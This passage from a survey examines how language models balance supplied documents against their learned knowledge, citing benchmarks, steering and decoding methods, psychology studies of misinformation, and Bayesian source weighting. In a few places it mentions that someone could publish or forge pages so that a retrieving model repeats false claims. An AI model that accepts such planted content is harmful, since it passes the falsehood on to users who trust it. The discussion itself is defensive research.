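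Lee and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the method's comparison, because removing the document also means rewriting the instruction to use it. They separated the two effects by comparing the full prompt with two others. One kept the document but told the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge, and the other kept the instruction but substituted an unrelated document. Changing the document affected the model's word choices much more overall. The instruction mattered mainly when the document contradicted what the model had learned, which suggests that developers can amplify the instruction's effect strongly without doing much harm in other cases.

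Their method therefore amplifies the instruction's effect twice as strongly as the passage's. It gained 7.2 points on altered passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but it requires a third run of the model for each token. The small gain on ordinary passages matters because a developer rarely knows in advance which documents will contradict the model.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, changed the model's internal state instead. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of prompts that contained only a question, then did the same for prompts that also contained a passage contradicting the model's learned answer. The difference between the two averages defines a direction in which the activations can be moved. Moving them one way along it makes the model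 more likely to give the passage's answer, and moving them the other way favors the learned answer.

On NQ-Swap, this raised the share of answers that gave only the passage's version in all four models tested. The share rose from 37% to 56% in Qwen3-8B and from 49% to 56% in Llama-3.1-8B. A direction found with simple factual conflicts also helped the models use retrieved documents, long conversations and explicit rules. If the weights are available, a developer could therefore set how much a model relies on the document over its own beliefs for each application, without retraining it.

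Training on altered passages makes the change permanent. As in NQ-Swap, the developer takes a passage whose answer the model can already give from memory and replaces that answer. If the model learned a limit of 4 grams, one copy of a leaflet might give it as 3 grams and another as 5, and training rewards the printed figure. Because the replacements are arbitrary, the model can't predict them from its earlier training. Answering "4 grams" from memory keeps producing errors, and each correction to the weights makes the model rely a little more on the passage.

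The developer can also train on pairs of responses, marking the passage's answer as preferred and the remembered one as rejected. Either way, the finished model needs only one run per token. But the altered passages are deliberately false, so this training rewards the model for repeating false statements. Whether that makes it more credulous elsewhere would need separate testing.

### Scoring an answer against its document

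Developers can measure how faithful a model is to a document without settling what is true, because they can compare its answer with the document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a widely used test of this faithfulness. An answer is grounded if the supplied material supports its claims. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts written by people, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to use nothing else. Jacovi and colleagues explicitly require a model to leave outside knowledge out of its answer, even when that knowledge contradicts the document.

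*Thomson* (2026), a report on a model from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, explains its scoring with an example. The prompt supplies a document on how US courts have interpreted a budget provision about medical marijuana and asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" The answer has to identify the court's conclusion, and every legal statement in it has to trace back to the document. A lawyer reviewing the answer would want to check the same things.

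Other language models judge each answer in two steps. They first reject answers that don't properly address the request. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply only that the company "faced challenges," which the document supports but which tells the user almost nothing. The judges then reject any answer that contains even one claim the document doesn't support. Each judge's score is the percentage of answers that pass both steps, and the benchmark averages the judges' scores.

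In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (December 2025) updated the judges and published results for 15 models. They also tested the same models on difficult closed-book questions. These are some of the scores, though newer models have since overtaken all the models shown.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
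| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Developers can't assume that a more knowledgeable model will ground its answers more faithfully in a document. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more closed-book questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored about five points lower on grounding. OpenAI's o3 slightly outperformed GPT-5 on closed-book questions, but its grounding score was only about half as high.

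The judges make many mistakes. When Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed 79% of the time, because most of the answers were grounded. The researchers preferred these two because they better balanced catching ungrounded answers with accepting grounded ones. Judging from the published figures, GPT-5 caught about two thirds of the ungrounded answers but failed more than a quarter of the grounded ones. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them is unfaithful.

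A model can also score low without overriding its document, by adding true background information, inventing a detail or giving a vague answer. The benchmark measures how well a model sticks to its source more than whether it trusts the source over its own beliefs, because the prompts weren't designed to make the two conflict.

Other tests measure some of these failures separately. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models and found that how well a model finds facts in documents is distinct from how often it invents them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both scored around 91% at finding facts, but differed greatly in how often they made them up. The company Vectara runs another leaderboard, based on summaries of a private set of articles. Summaries are a natural test for this position because readers expect them to contain only the article's claims.

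### When the document is false

The main objection is that an answer faithful to a false document is still false. If a leaflet misprints a limit of 3 grams as 30, a model that repeats the figure could harm a patient who asks how much she can take, even though its answer would get a high grounding score. The same concern applies to search results. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) warns that following a context directly increases the risk of being misled when the context "cannot be blindly trusted."

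Supporters can reply that checking documents is a separate job. A hospital can have pharmacists approve the leaflets in its collection, remove old editions and record who made each change. The model then only has to report the approved text accurately, and an auditor can test each part of the system separately. If the model made unseen corrections, the pharmacists couldn't predict what it would tell patients. Shi and colleagues similarly describe their aim as overriding prior knowledge with "reliable and trusted information."

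This reply is persuasive when someone has checked the document. It suits a hospital's approved leaflets, a company's current policies or a software library's official documentation, all of which have an identifiable owner. It is much weaker when a question triggers an open web search, because the search component selects pages for relevance and may give the model a forged leaflet that no person has reviewed. The patient who pasted in her own leaflet chose it, but she may have no way of knowing that it contains a misprint.

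A model could report the leaflet's figure and add a separate warning that other sources give a lower one. Zahraei and colleagues would count that answer as faithful, but it would probably fail under the FACTS Grounding rules because the leaflet doesn't support the warning. Developers who train models to maximize that score would therefore discourage a warning that barely conflicts with following the document, since the patient would still learn exactly what her leaflet says.

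## The case for keeping well-founded knowledge

If a misprinted leaflet gives a limit of 30 grams but thousands of texts in a model's training data put it at about 4 grams, the model has strong evidence against the leaflet's figure. Those who favor keeping well-founded knowledge argue that a single source shouldn't outweigh that evidence just because it is in the prompt.

People who think a model should keep its well-founded knowledge are concerned with questions about the world to which the model has learned a well-established answer. They can accept much of the case for following documents. A model can't learn from training what notice period a particular lease requires, so it has no well-founded knowledge to protect there. They also don't object when a model reports a leaflet's figure to a user who asked what the leaflet says.

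Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, a review of why people accept false claims, explain why repetition is some evidence of truth. A true statement has countless possible false alternatives, so people see "Washington, DC, is the capital of the United States" far more often than the same sentence about Nashville or El Paso. Training relies on the same regularity when it gives a high probability to the answer that most texts share. But repetition is weaker evidence when texts copy one another. Marsh and Yang also describe research in which people treated a claim repeated by one source much like a claim made by several. A thousand web pages that copy one encyclopedia's mistake are closer to one source than to a thousand, so well-founded knowledge has to rest on agreement among sources that reached the claim independently.

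When knowledge meets that standard, even a good document will usually be wrong when the two disagree. Suppose a model is right about 99% of such facts, documents are right about 98% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 questions, the document will be wrong and the model right 198 times, while the reverse will happen 98 times. A model that always followed the document would therefore be wrong in about two thirds of these disagreements. The percentages are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever the model is the more reliable source.

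The harm also grows with the number of users. A false leaflet that one patient pastes in can mislead only her, but a search component may retrieve the same false page for everyone who asks. That page might be satire, or someone might have published it to influence the model. If the model repeats whatever it finds, anyone who controls those pages also controls its answers. They would normally need far more text to change a widely repeated fact in the training data, and they would have to add it before training. The model can therefore check a page against learned knowledge that the page's publisher doesn't control.

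### Readers who knew the answer

Lipson's schoolchildren kept old beliefs that a text had corrected. Adults also make the opposite mistake and take false statements from a text even when they know better. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that mentioned real-world facts. *Facts from Fiction* (Houts, 2021), a thesis that adapts the experiment, gives an example of how the stories varied. In one version, the narrator sails across the Pacific, the largest ocean in the world. A misleading version names the Atlantic instead, and a neutral version mentions the largest ocean without naming it. After reading, people worked on a visual puzzle and then took a general knowledge test.

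The misleading versions made people less likely to answer correctly and more likely to give the story's wrong answer. Reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect. People knew they were using the stories, yet reading them also increased their belief that they had known the "facts" before the experiment, even for wrong answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the story.

Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, asked people factual questions two weeks before they read stories containing errors, then asked the questions again afterwards. Some people who had first answered correctly later repeated a story's error, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb, even when they had given their first answer with the highest level of confidence. Knowing a fact beforehand did not measurably reduce how much the stories misled people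 about it.

Psychologists call this knowledge neglect, because people have the knowledge but fail to use it. A well-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two," although the Ark was Noah's. A psychologist who worked on the story experiments writes in The Conversation that 80% of participants in the original study missed the error, even though the researchers had warned them that some questions would be faulty. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) reports that Duke undergraduates missed the error in 41% of similar questions.

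People rarely miss errors that are far from the truth. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people overlook that it was Noah, but they notice the error if the question names Nixon. They also don't come away from a story believing that Pluto is the largest planet. A pharmacist who would notice a leaflet that misprints 4 grams as 30 might therefore miss one that misprints it as 5.

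### Getting readers to use what they know

In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) tested whether having to correct false claims would help readers resist them. They first measured how the claims affected readers who made no corrections. Twenty-eight students read a 19-page story whose characters discuss 16 topics, half accurately and half inaccurately. In one of the inaccurate discussions, a character cites a newspaper article claiming that frequent toothbrushing leads to gum disease. Other students, asked to choose between the true and false version of each claim, had picked the true one 92% of the time.

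After several minutes of puzzles, the readers judged whether statements about these topics were true in everyday life. When the story had made the false claim, they were wrong 29.4% of the time, about twice the 14.5% error rate of a separate group who had read an unrelated story. When it had made the true claim, their error rate was also 14.5%.

The researchers then asked a new group to correct any inaccurate statements in the story with a pencil. The gap between false and true claims shrank from about 15 percentage points to 4. In a larger experiment with 96 students, Rapp and colleagues removed the arguments supporting the claims and randomly assigned students to read, correct or highlight. The table shows how often each group later misjudged a statement.

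| Task while reading | Story made the true claim | Story made the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 9.4% | 19.5% |
| Correct errors | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Highlight errors | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Both tasks removed the extra errors on average, but they helped only where students noticed the false claim. Students in these two groups marked about five of the eight false claims. They later misjudged 2% to 4% of the statements about claims they had marked, compared with 23% to 27% of the statements about claims they had missed. Part of this difference may come from how well they knew each fact, since a student who is sure that seat belts save lives is more likely both to mark the error and to answer correctly later.

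Less demanding remedies have mostly failed. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that warning students about errors in the stories did not make them rely on the stories less. In *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge*, people repeated more of the errors when the text was presented more slowly, but fewer when they had to mark whether each sentence contained an error. Printing the critical information in red also backfired. Similarly, WashU's *Historical movies help students learn* reports that a general reminder that films can be inaccurate did nothing, but a warning about the specific inaccuracy eliminated its effect.

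These findings suggest that readers need to compare specific claims with what they know, and that general warnings to be careful achieve little. Even when people judged stories sentence by sentence, they caught about 30% of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%.

The comparison with language models is imperfect. These readers mostly read fiction, which gives little reason to check facts. Their mistakes also appeared after the text was gone, because the false claim had entered their memory, whereas a model makes its mistake while the document is still in its context. Still, in both cases the right answer was available and wasn't used.

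### When a document displaces what a model knows

In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) looked for the same failure in six models: OpenAI's o1-preview, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2 with 7 billion. For each model, they kept only the facts it got right in a closed-book test, then added a document to the prompt and asked multiple-choice questions that depended on those facts. Every question included "unknown" as an option. The standard instruction told the model to combine the given information with its own knowledge.

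Some of the documents were irrelevant, so the model could ignore them and answer from memory as it had before. But on one set of factual questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time, Llama 70B 55% and Qwen 81%, compared with 6% for o1-preview. The other models apparently treated the document as the only possible source of an answer.

Other questions needed one fact from the document and one from memory. For example, to give the shape of the planet where Z-man was born, a model needs the document for the fact that Z-man was born on Earth and its memory for the fact that Earth is spherical. The table shows how often each model chose "unknown" on such questions about invented organisms.

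| Model | No document | Document with the missing fact | Same document, told to use its own knowledge | Both facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 66% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 60% | 27% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 76% | 68% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 63% | 24% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 59% | 34% | 13% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 40% | 81% | 74% | 29% |

Without a document, "unknown" was a reasonable choice, because the model lacked one of the two facts and could only guess. The document supplied that fact, yet every model except o1-preview then chose "unknown" more often, and most models answered fewer of these questions correctly. The last column shows that they could usually combine the two facts when both were in the prompt, so the main difficulty was supplying the other fact from memory.

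Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which Llama 70B answered correctly on its own but failed when given a document. In 93.5% of them, it relied on the document and the answer options, sometimes stating that it had too little information. When a document contradicted a known fact, few models other than o1-preview kept their own answer more than 10% of the time.

The researchers suspect that the cause is further training on examples of instructions and answers. Some of these examples include a document and others don't, so a model learns to answer from either the document or memory and gets little practice using both. They did not test this explanation.

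All six models are more than two years old, and o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better, so current models may not be as bad. But the 2026 results of Ahmed and colleagues with outdated documents show that the problem hasn't disappeared.

The questions that need both sources are the strongest part of this evidence for the second position. The document in these questions was true and relevant, so supporters of following the document cannot reply that a false document is its owner's responsibility. For example, a patient might paste in a leaflet saying that people with kidney disease should avoid a medicine, then ask whether she can take it with her diagnosis of "nephritis." To answer from the leaflet, the model has to combine it with its existing knowledge that nephritis is a kidney disease.

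### Prompts and training for resistance

The easiest remedy is to change the instruction. When Cheng and colleagues told models to use their own knowledge if the document contradicted it, the share of conflicts in which models kept their own answer almost doubled. A stronger version also required models to write down what they knew about the question before answering. This raised the share further, although it seldom passed 60% on scientific and factual questions. With irrelevant documents, the stronger version reduced GPT-4o's "unknown" answers from 50% to under 1%.

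The researchers don't recommend either instruction for practical use, because both tell the model in advance which source to trust. A model told to trust its own knowledge, and which had learned that a limit was 4 grams, would also reject a regulator's announcement that the limit is now 3 grams.

A better instruction would ask the model to compare the leaflet with its own knowledge, without telling it which to trust. The model could write the answer it would have given without the leaflet, note that the leaflet differs, and look for a reason before replying. Rapp's readers did something similar when they corrected the story with a pencil, which made them compare each claim with their own knowledge. Cheng and colleagues suggest making recall a separate first step. A developer could run that step before adding the document, so the document can't influence what the model recalls, and then give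 the model both answers to compare. The extra run takes time and costs money, and the model still has to decide which answer is right.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to resist false documents. The model produces many answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. To teach the model when to use a document and when to use its own knowledge, developers pair questions with true, false and irrelevant documents and always reward the true answer. The model then misses the reward if it copies a false document or ignores a true one when its own knowledge is wrong.

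How much a model gains by checking documents during training depends on how many of them are false. Suppose that it answers 70% of the questions correctly from memory and that half of the documents are false. The model would earn the reward 50% of the time if it always followed the document and 70% of the time if it always ignored it. If it could recognize every false document, it would earn the reward 85% of the time, because it would be right whenever the document was true and 70% of the time otherwise. If only 5% of the documents were false, it would earn the reward 95% of the time by always following them, and perfect checking would raise this to just 98.5%. Training on realistic, mostly accurate documents would therefore give a model little incentive to learn to check them.

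People seem to respond to the frequency of errors too. Participants in *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) overlooked many faulty questions but were better at catching them when they were more common. However, adding extra false documents to the training mixture could cause the blanket distrust that Sun, Chow and colleagues saw after training only on misleading hints.

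### When the well-founded answer is out of date

The most serious difficulty for this position is that a model can have excellent grounds for an answer that is no longer true. A model trained just before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* would have had four decades of independent, competent texts supporting its answer that *Chevron* was good law, and a single court opinion made that answer wrong. The model's confidence would not help, because the model could not have learned from the older texts that the law would change.

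The earlier calculation comes out differently for facts of this kind. If changes since training have reduced the model's accuracy to 90% while documents remain 98% accurate, then in 10,000 questions the document will be right and the model wrong 980 times, and the reverse will happen 180 times. Following the document is now right in 84% of these disagreements.

Defenders of this position can answer that a model should protect only knowledge that is unlikely to change. It can safely keep the year a war ended or the chemical formula of water, but it should be much readier to revise what it believes about office-holders, prices, laws and software functions. Cheng and colleagues similarly think models should defend common sense because it rarely goes out of date. The models they tested resisted false documents better on common-sense questions.

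But how firmly these models held a fact seemed to depend on how familiar it was, and familiar facts aren't always stable. GPT-4o mini and Llama 70B kept their own answer in up to nearly 80% of conflicts on the most popular subjects, almost twice the share for the least popular. The reigning football world champions are a very popular subject, but a model's answer about them can be wrong within a day of the final. A developer who simply makes a model more resistant to contradicting documents may therefore cause it to keep outdated answers about some of the facts that change most visibly.

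A document can be easier to trust when it explains why it differs from other texts. If a leaflet gives a limit of 3 grams without comment, the model has to guess why other texts give 4. If the leaflet adds that the regulator lowered the limit from 4 grams this year, the older texts no longer count against it. A forger can add the same sentence, so a model with a search tool should still look for the regulator's announcement.

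The misprint of 30 grams is different because a regulator can revise a limit but can't change how much of the medicine the body tolerates. If the model has learned that 30 grams is a dangerous overdose, a recent date on the leaflet is no reason to doubt that.

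## The case for weighing each source by its reliability

When a document contradicts what a model believes, which one is more likely to be right depends on how accurate each usually is. People who favor weighing the two sources conclude that developers shouldn't fix a preference for either one in advance, and that a model should move toward the document as far as the evidence warrants.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) begins its argument for this position with a well-known failure. In May 2024, a search engine's AI-written answers advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. The model had repeated a forum joke and a satirical article, although it had learned better in training. Always trusting memory would have prevented both answers, but it would also have discarded every correction that a search returned.

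To compare such rules, Pham Van and Tran give a system one point for a right answer, take one away for a wrong answer and count a refusal to answer as zero. If a share *f* of the documents is right, a fixed rule earns on average

score = *f* × score on right documents + (1 − *f*) × score on wrong documents

This is a straight line when plotted against *f* from 0 to 1. The line climbs steeply for a rule that always follows the document and is flat for a rule that ignores documents. Someone who knew *f* could choose whichever rule had the higher line, and no single rule can match that at every value of *f*.

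They tested this on a benchmark that keeps each question the same and changes only the facts supplied with it. With a Qwen model, the methods that followed the supplied facts, or left the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 out of 100 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when the crucial fact was wrong. None of the 13 existing methods did well in both cases.

### The leaflet in odds form

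Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares the chance that this source would make the claim if the claim were true with the chance that it would make the claim if the claim were false.

Suppose a medicine's daily limit is either 3 or 4 grams, and a model, based on what it learned in training, gives 3 grams a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A user then supplies an official leaflet that gives 3 grams. If the limit is 3, there is a 95% chance that an official leaflet will say so. If the limit is 4, there is a 2% chance that the leaflet will still say 3, because of a misprint or an old edition. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5, so the odds become 47.5 to 9 and the probability of 3 grams rises to about 84%.

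Suppose the user instead supplies an anonymous web page with the same sentence. Such pages are careless, so one is only three times as likely to give 3 grams when that is the limit as when it isn't. The odds that the limit is 3 grams become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, and 4 grams remains the better answer. The difference in reliability therefore changes which answer is justified, even though the sentence and the model's prior knowledge are the same. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the model should change its answer only if the source has a likelihood ratio above 9.

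Both fixed preferences are extreme cases of this weighing. The official documentation of a software library has such a high likelihood ratio that what the model learned from older code hardly matters. With the leaflet misprinted as 30 grams, the model's prior belief outweighs the document. If the model puts the odds of a 30-gram limit at one to a million, and an official leaflet is a thousand times as likely to print 30 when that is the limit as when it isn't, the odds are still a thousand to one against it.

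What the model should tell the user depends on the harm a mistake would do as well as on the probability of each answer. Under Pham Van and Tran's scoring, answering raises the score on average whenever the best answer is more than 50% likely. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead of one, the threshold would rise to 90%, and the model would do better to report the disagreement than to rely on the official leaflet's 84% and give one figure without qualification. One wrong answer can also be more harmful than the other. A patient who wrongly hears "3 grams" takes less than she could, while one who wrongly hears "4 grams" takes too much, so a 25% chance that the limit is 3 may be reason enough to suggest the lower figure for now.

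### Reading past a writer's mistakes

Some psychologists use Bayes' rule to explain how people read sentences that seem wrong. On the noisy-channel account, readers treat the words on the page as a possibly damaged copy of what the writer meant. The probability of a meaning is then proportional to

P(the writer meant this) × P(a slip turned it into these words)

*Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, 2013) tests the account with sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter." In the literal reading, the candle receives the daughter. But if the writer left out "to" before "the daughter," the intended meaning is ordinary, and the daughter receives the candle. The experimenters asked whether the daughter received something, and a "yes" showed that the reader had mentally corrected the sentence.

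The results matched four predictions. People repaired a sentence more often when it needed fewer changes. According to MIT News, they took a sentence literally about 50% of the time when one change would repair it and about 97% of the time when it needed two. They more readily assumed that the writer had dropped a word than added one, which is rational because a writer can drop only the few words in the sentence but could add any word in the language. They made more repairs when the surrounding text seemed to contain many errors, and fewer when the experiment contained many odd sentences, which suggested that the writer meant them.

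Context also affects how people interpret a sentence, because it changes which meanings they expect. In *The Effect of Context on Noisy-Channel Sentence Comprehension*, Chen, Nathaniel and colleagues tested sentences such as "The girl tossed the apple the boy." In their last experiment, with 729 participants, people read such sentences literally 48% of the time without context. The figure fell to 30% after two sentences in which the children went apple picking and the boy wanted an apple. For sentences like "The pizza ate the boy," where readers must swap two nouns to get a plausible meaning, context made no reliable difference (80% literal readings without it and 76% with it).

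Readers also seem to know which slips are common. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked people to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer may have meant "gifts" or "is." Changing "gift" to "gifts" takes one letter, but speakers get the verb wrong more often than the noun. People's corrections reflected both what the writer was likely to mean and how often each slip happens.

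If this account is right, some of what looks like distortion is a sensible inference about what the writer meant. Suppose a leaflet prints "30 grams" where the manufacturer wrote "3.0 grams." A reader who answers "3 grams" contradicts the leaflet but correctly infers what the manufacturer meant. Researchers who counted that answer as an override would be treating a good inference as a mistake.

The defence covers only part of the evidence on human readers. A misprint can explain one odd word or figure, but it can't easily explain a whole passage, such as the one about sunlight that sixth-graders recalled in line with their old beliefs. The account itself implies that readers should take a text literally if correcting it would require many changes. The account also doesn't fit the people who read in a story that the Atlantic is the largest ocean and later repeated it. If they had taken "Atlantic"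 for a slip, they would have understood it as "Pacific".

Psychologists also disagree about whether readers who give a plausible answer have weighed anything. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* calls the source of these non-literal readings controversial. Some researchers think readers misanalyze the sentence, while others think readers understand it correctly and go wrong only when they answer the question. *Multiple Solutions to the Same Problem* offers another explanation, in which people save effort by taking in some of the words and guessing the rest from what would be plausible. On that view, the people who answer "two" to the question about Moses and the ark missed the name, rather than inferring that the speaker meant Noah.

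Even a correct inference about the writer's meaning can be the wrong answer, since a proofreader needs to know that the leaflet prints 30.

### How far a document moves a model

A model that weighed its sources well would move further for a reliable document than for an unreliable one, and less on facts it had good reason to be sure of. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced two scores that measure the movement. The persuasion score of a text is the change it causes in the model's probabilities for each possible answer:

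persuasion = sum over answers of P(answer with the text) × log [P(answer with the text) ÷ P(answer without it)]

A text that changes nothing has a persuasion score of 0. If a model followed the leaflet calculation exactly, the official leaflet would move it from 10% to 84% and score 1.51, while the anonymous page would move it from 10% to 25% and score 0.09. A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score of many different texts placed before it, so it measures how easily the model's answer to that question can change.

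Du and colleagues calculated both scores for six Pythia models, using 122 kinds of fact, such as countries' capitals and official languages. Half of the people, places and things in the questions were real and half were invented. In some respects, the models behaved consistently with Bayes' rule. Texts that mentioned the subject of the question were more persuasive than texts that didn't. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real subjects were significantly harder to change than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for facts that appeared more often in the training data, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

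But adding "Definitely" to the start of a claim made it more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions. Anyone can type "Definitely," so the word should hardly affect the likelihood ratio. The scores can reveal such a bias, but they don't measure how far a model should have moved, and a convincing forgery could score as high as the official leaflet. They also don't show whether a text moved the model toward the answer the text supports. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a score for how far a text shifts the model's probabilities toward a chosen target.

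### Comparing two answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, turned this position into a goal for developers called situated faithfulness, which means answering correctly whether the document is right or wrong. To measure it, they gave models each question twice, once with a correct document and once with an incorrect one, and averaged the two accuracies. The highest possible score depends on what the model knows, because it could get everything right with correct documents but can do no better than its closed-book accuracy with incorrect ones.

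The researchers compared two ways of choosing between the sources. In both, the model first writes one answer from memory and another from the document. In the rule-based approach, a program then applies a fixed test, such as keeping the remembered answer if the model's confidence in it is above 50%. In the self-guided approach, the model reasons in words, recalling the facts behind its own answer and checking the document against them before deciding which answer to give. A shorter version replaces these steps with a warning to the model that the document may be wrong.

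The table gives average scores over six sets of questions. The last column is the highest score each model could have reached.

| Model | No document | Document added | Best rule | Best self-guided | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 53.9 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 51.7 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.4 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 55.7 | 73.7 |

Self-guided reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 24.2 points and GPT-4o mini's by 17.8, compared with simply adding the document. Llama 3, a much smaller model, did better with a fixed rule. It sometimes recalled the right facts but failed to use them. When asked which city Richard Daley had led for 21 years, it stated that he was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, then accepted a document that named Philadelphia. Training on examples of good and bad reasoning about such conflicts raised Llama 3's score to 62.4,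 8.9 points above its step-by-step reasoning without that training.

These gains depend heavily on the choice to make half of the documents false. Averaged over the six sets, GPT-4o mini answered 93% of questions correctly when simply given a true document and 10% when given a false one. With the step-by-step method, the figures were 87% and 52%. That method lowers accuracy by six points on true documents and raises it by 42 on false ones, so it reduces overall accuracy once more than about 87% of documents are true. With the short warning, the figures were 92% and 46%, and it would improve overall accuracy until about 96% of documents were true. A hospital with well-kept leaflets could exceed both thresholds, so even a method designed to weigh sources can act like a fixed rule if the model isn't told how reliable the documents are.

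### Detecting a conflict from the model's uncertainty

Huang and colleagues compare whole answers, while *Parameters vs. Context* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the balance between the document and the model's own knowledge as the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). Its method, CK-PLUG, uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and rises as the probabilities become more even.

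At each step, the method calculates the entropy with and without the document. Documents that support what a model has learned usually make it more certain, while documents that contradict it often make it less certain. If the entropy rises when the document is present, CK-PLUG treats the token as a conflict and combines two scores for each possible token:

score = *α* × log P(without document) + (1 − *α*) × log [P(with document) ÷ P(without document)]

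The first part represents what the model learned, and the second represents what the document added. A developer can set *α* by hand, from 0 (document alone) to 1 (memory alone). In the automatic version, *α* is the entropy with the document divided by the sum of the two entropies, so memory gets more weight when the document leaves the model uncertain.

For example, suppose a model gives "3 grams" a probability of 10% without a leaflet and 40% with it. The entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, so the method detects a conflict. It sets *α* to 0.67, and the probability of "3 grams" falls from 40% to 29%.

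Setting *α* by hand gave wide control over how much Llama 3 8B relied on its memory. When the documents contained false answers, the model normally gave the remembered answer in 42.1% of the cases where it gave either that answer or the document's. Changing *α* could lower this share to 9.9% or raise it to 71.9%. The automatic version brought smaller gains. *Parameters vs. Context* reports that it improved scores in 20 of 24 combinations of four models and six ordinary tasks with retrieved documents, mostly by less than two points. The largest gain was 6.4 points, for Llama 2 on checking whether claims were true.

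On Pham Van and Tran's benchmark, where many of the supplied facts were wrong or missing, CK-PLUG did worse than no adjustment. Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.4 with it and 27.5 without it. The leaflet example shows that uncertainty is a poor measure of reliability. If a forgery is persuasive enough to raise the model's probability for "3 grams" from 10% to 97%, the entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.19 bits, so CK-PLUG detects no conflict.

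Pham Van and Tran argue more generally that the size of a disagreement between a document and a model can't show which to trust. If a leaflet gives 3 grams and the model has learned 4, the gap is the same whichever is right. This is a problem for AdaCAD, a method that amplifies the document more strongly the more it changes the model's predictions. In their measurements with wrong supplied facts, AdaCAD's average weight was nearly the same for questions that Llama could answer from memory (0.375) as for those it couldn't (0.367). On the questions it could answer, wrong facts led the unmodified model to a wrong answer 20% of the time, and AdaCAD raised this to 70%.

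Their own system estimates how reliable each source is. It prompts the model six times for notes from its existing knowledge about the supplied facts, and a small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true. Another trained component then assigns a probability to each candidate answer. Finally, the user states what share of documents in this setting is usually right, and the system multiplies the odds of the document's answer by a factor based on that share.

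Suppose the system was trained on data in which a quarter of the documents were right, and it gives the leaflet's answer a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. In a hospital where 90% of documents are right, the odds of a document being right are 27 times as high as in training (9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3). Multiplying the answer's odds by 27 gives 18 to 1, or a probability of 95%. On a part of the web where only 10% of documents are right, the odds of a document being right are a third of what they were in training, so the answer's odds fall to 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%.

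When given the correct share, the system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 27.5. It had no such advantage when the model had little relevant knowledge. On housing law questions, which Qwen mostly got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the document.

### Shared origins and unknown likelihoods

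Multiplying the odds by a document's likelihood ratio is valid only if the document adds information that the odds don't already reflect. Suppose that three anonymous pages all give 3 grams, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If their writers checked the limit independently, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:1, and the probability of 3 grams is 75%. If two of the pages copied the third, they add nothing, and the probability is 25%, the same as with one page.

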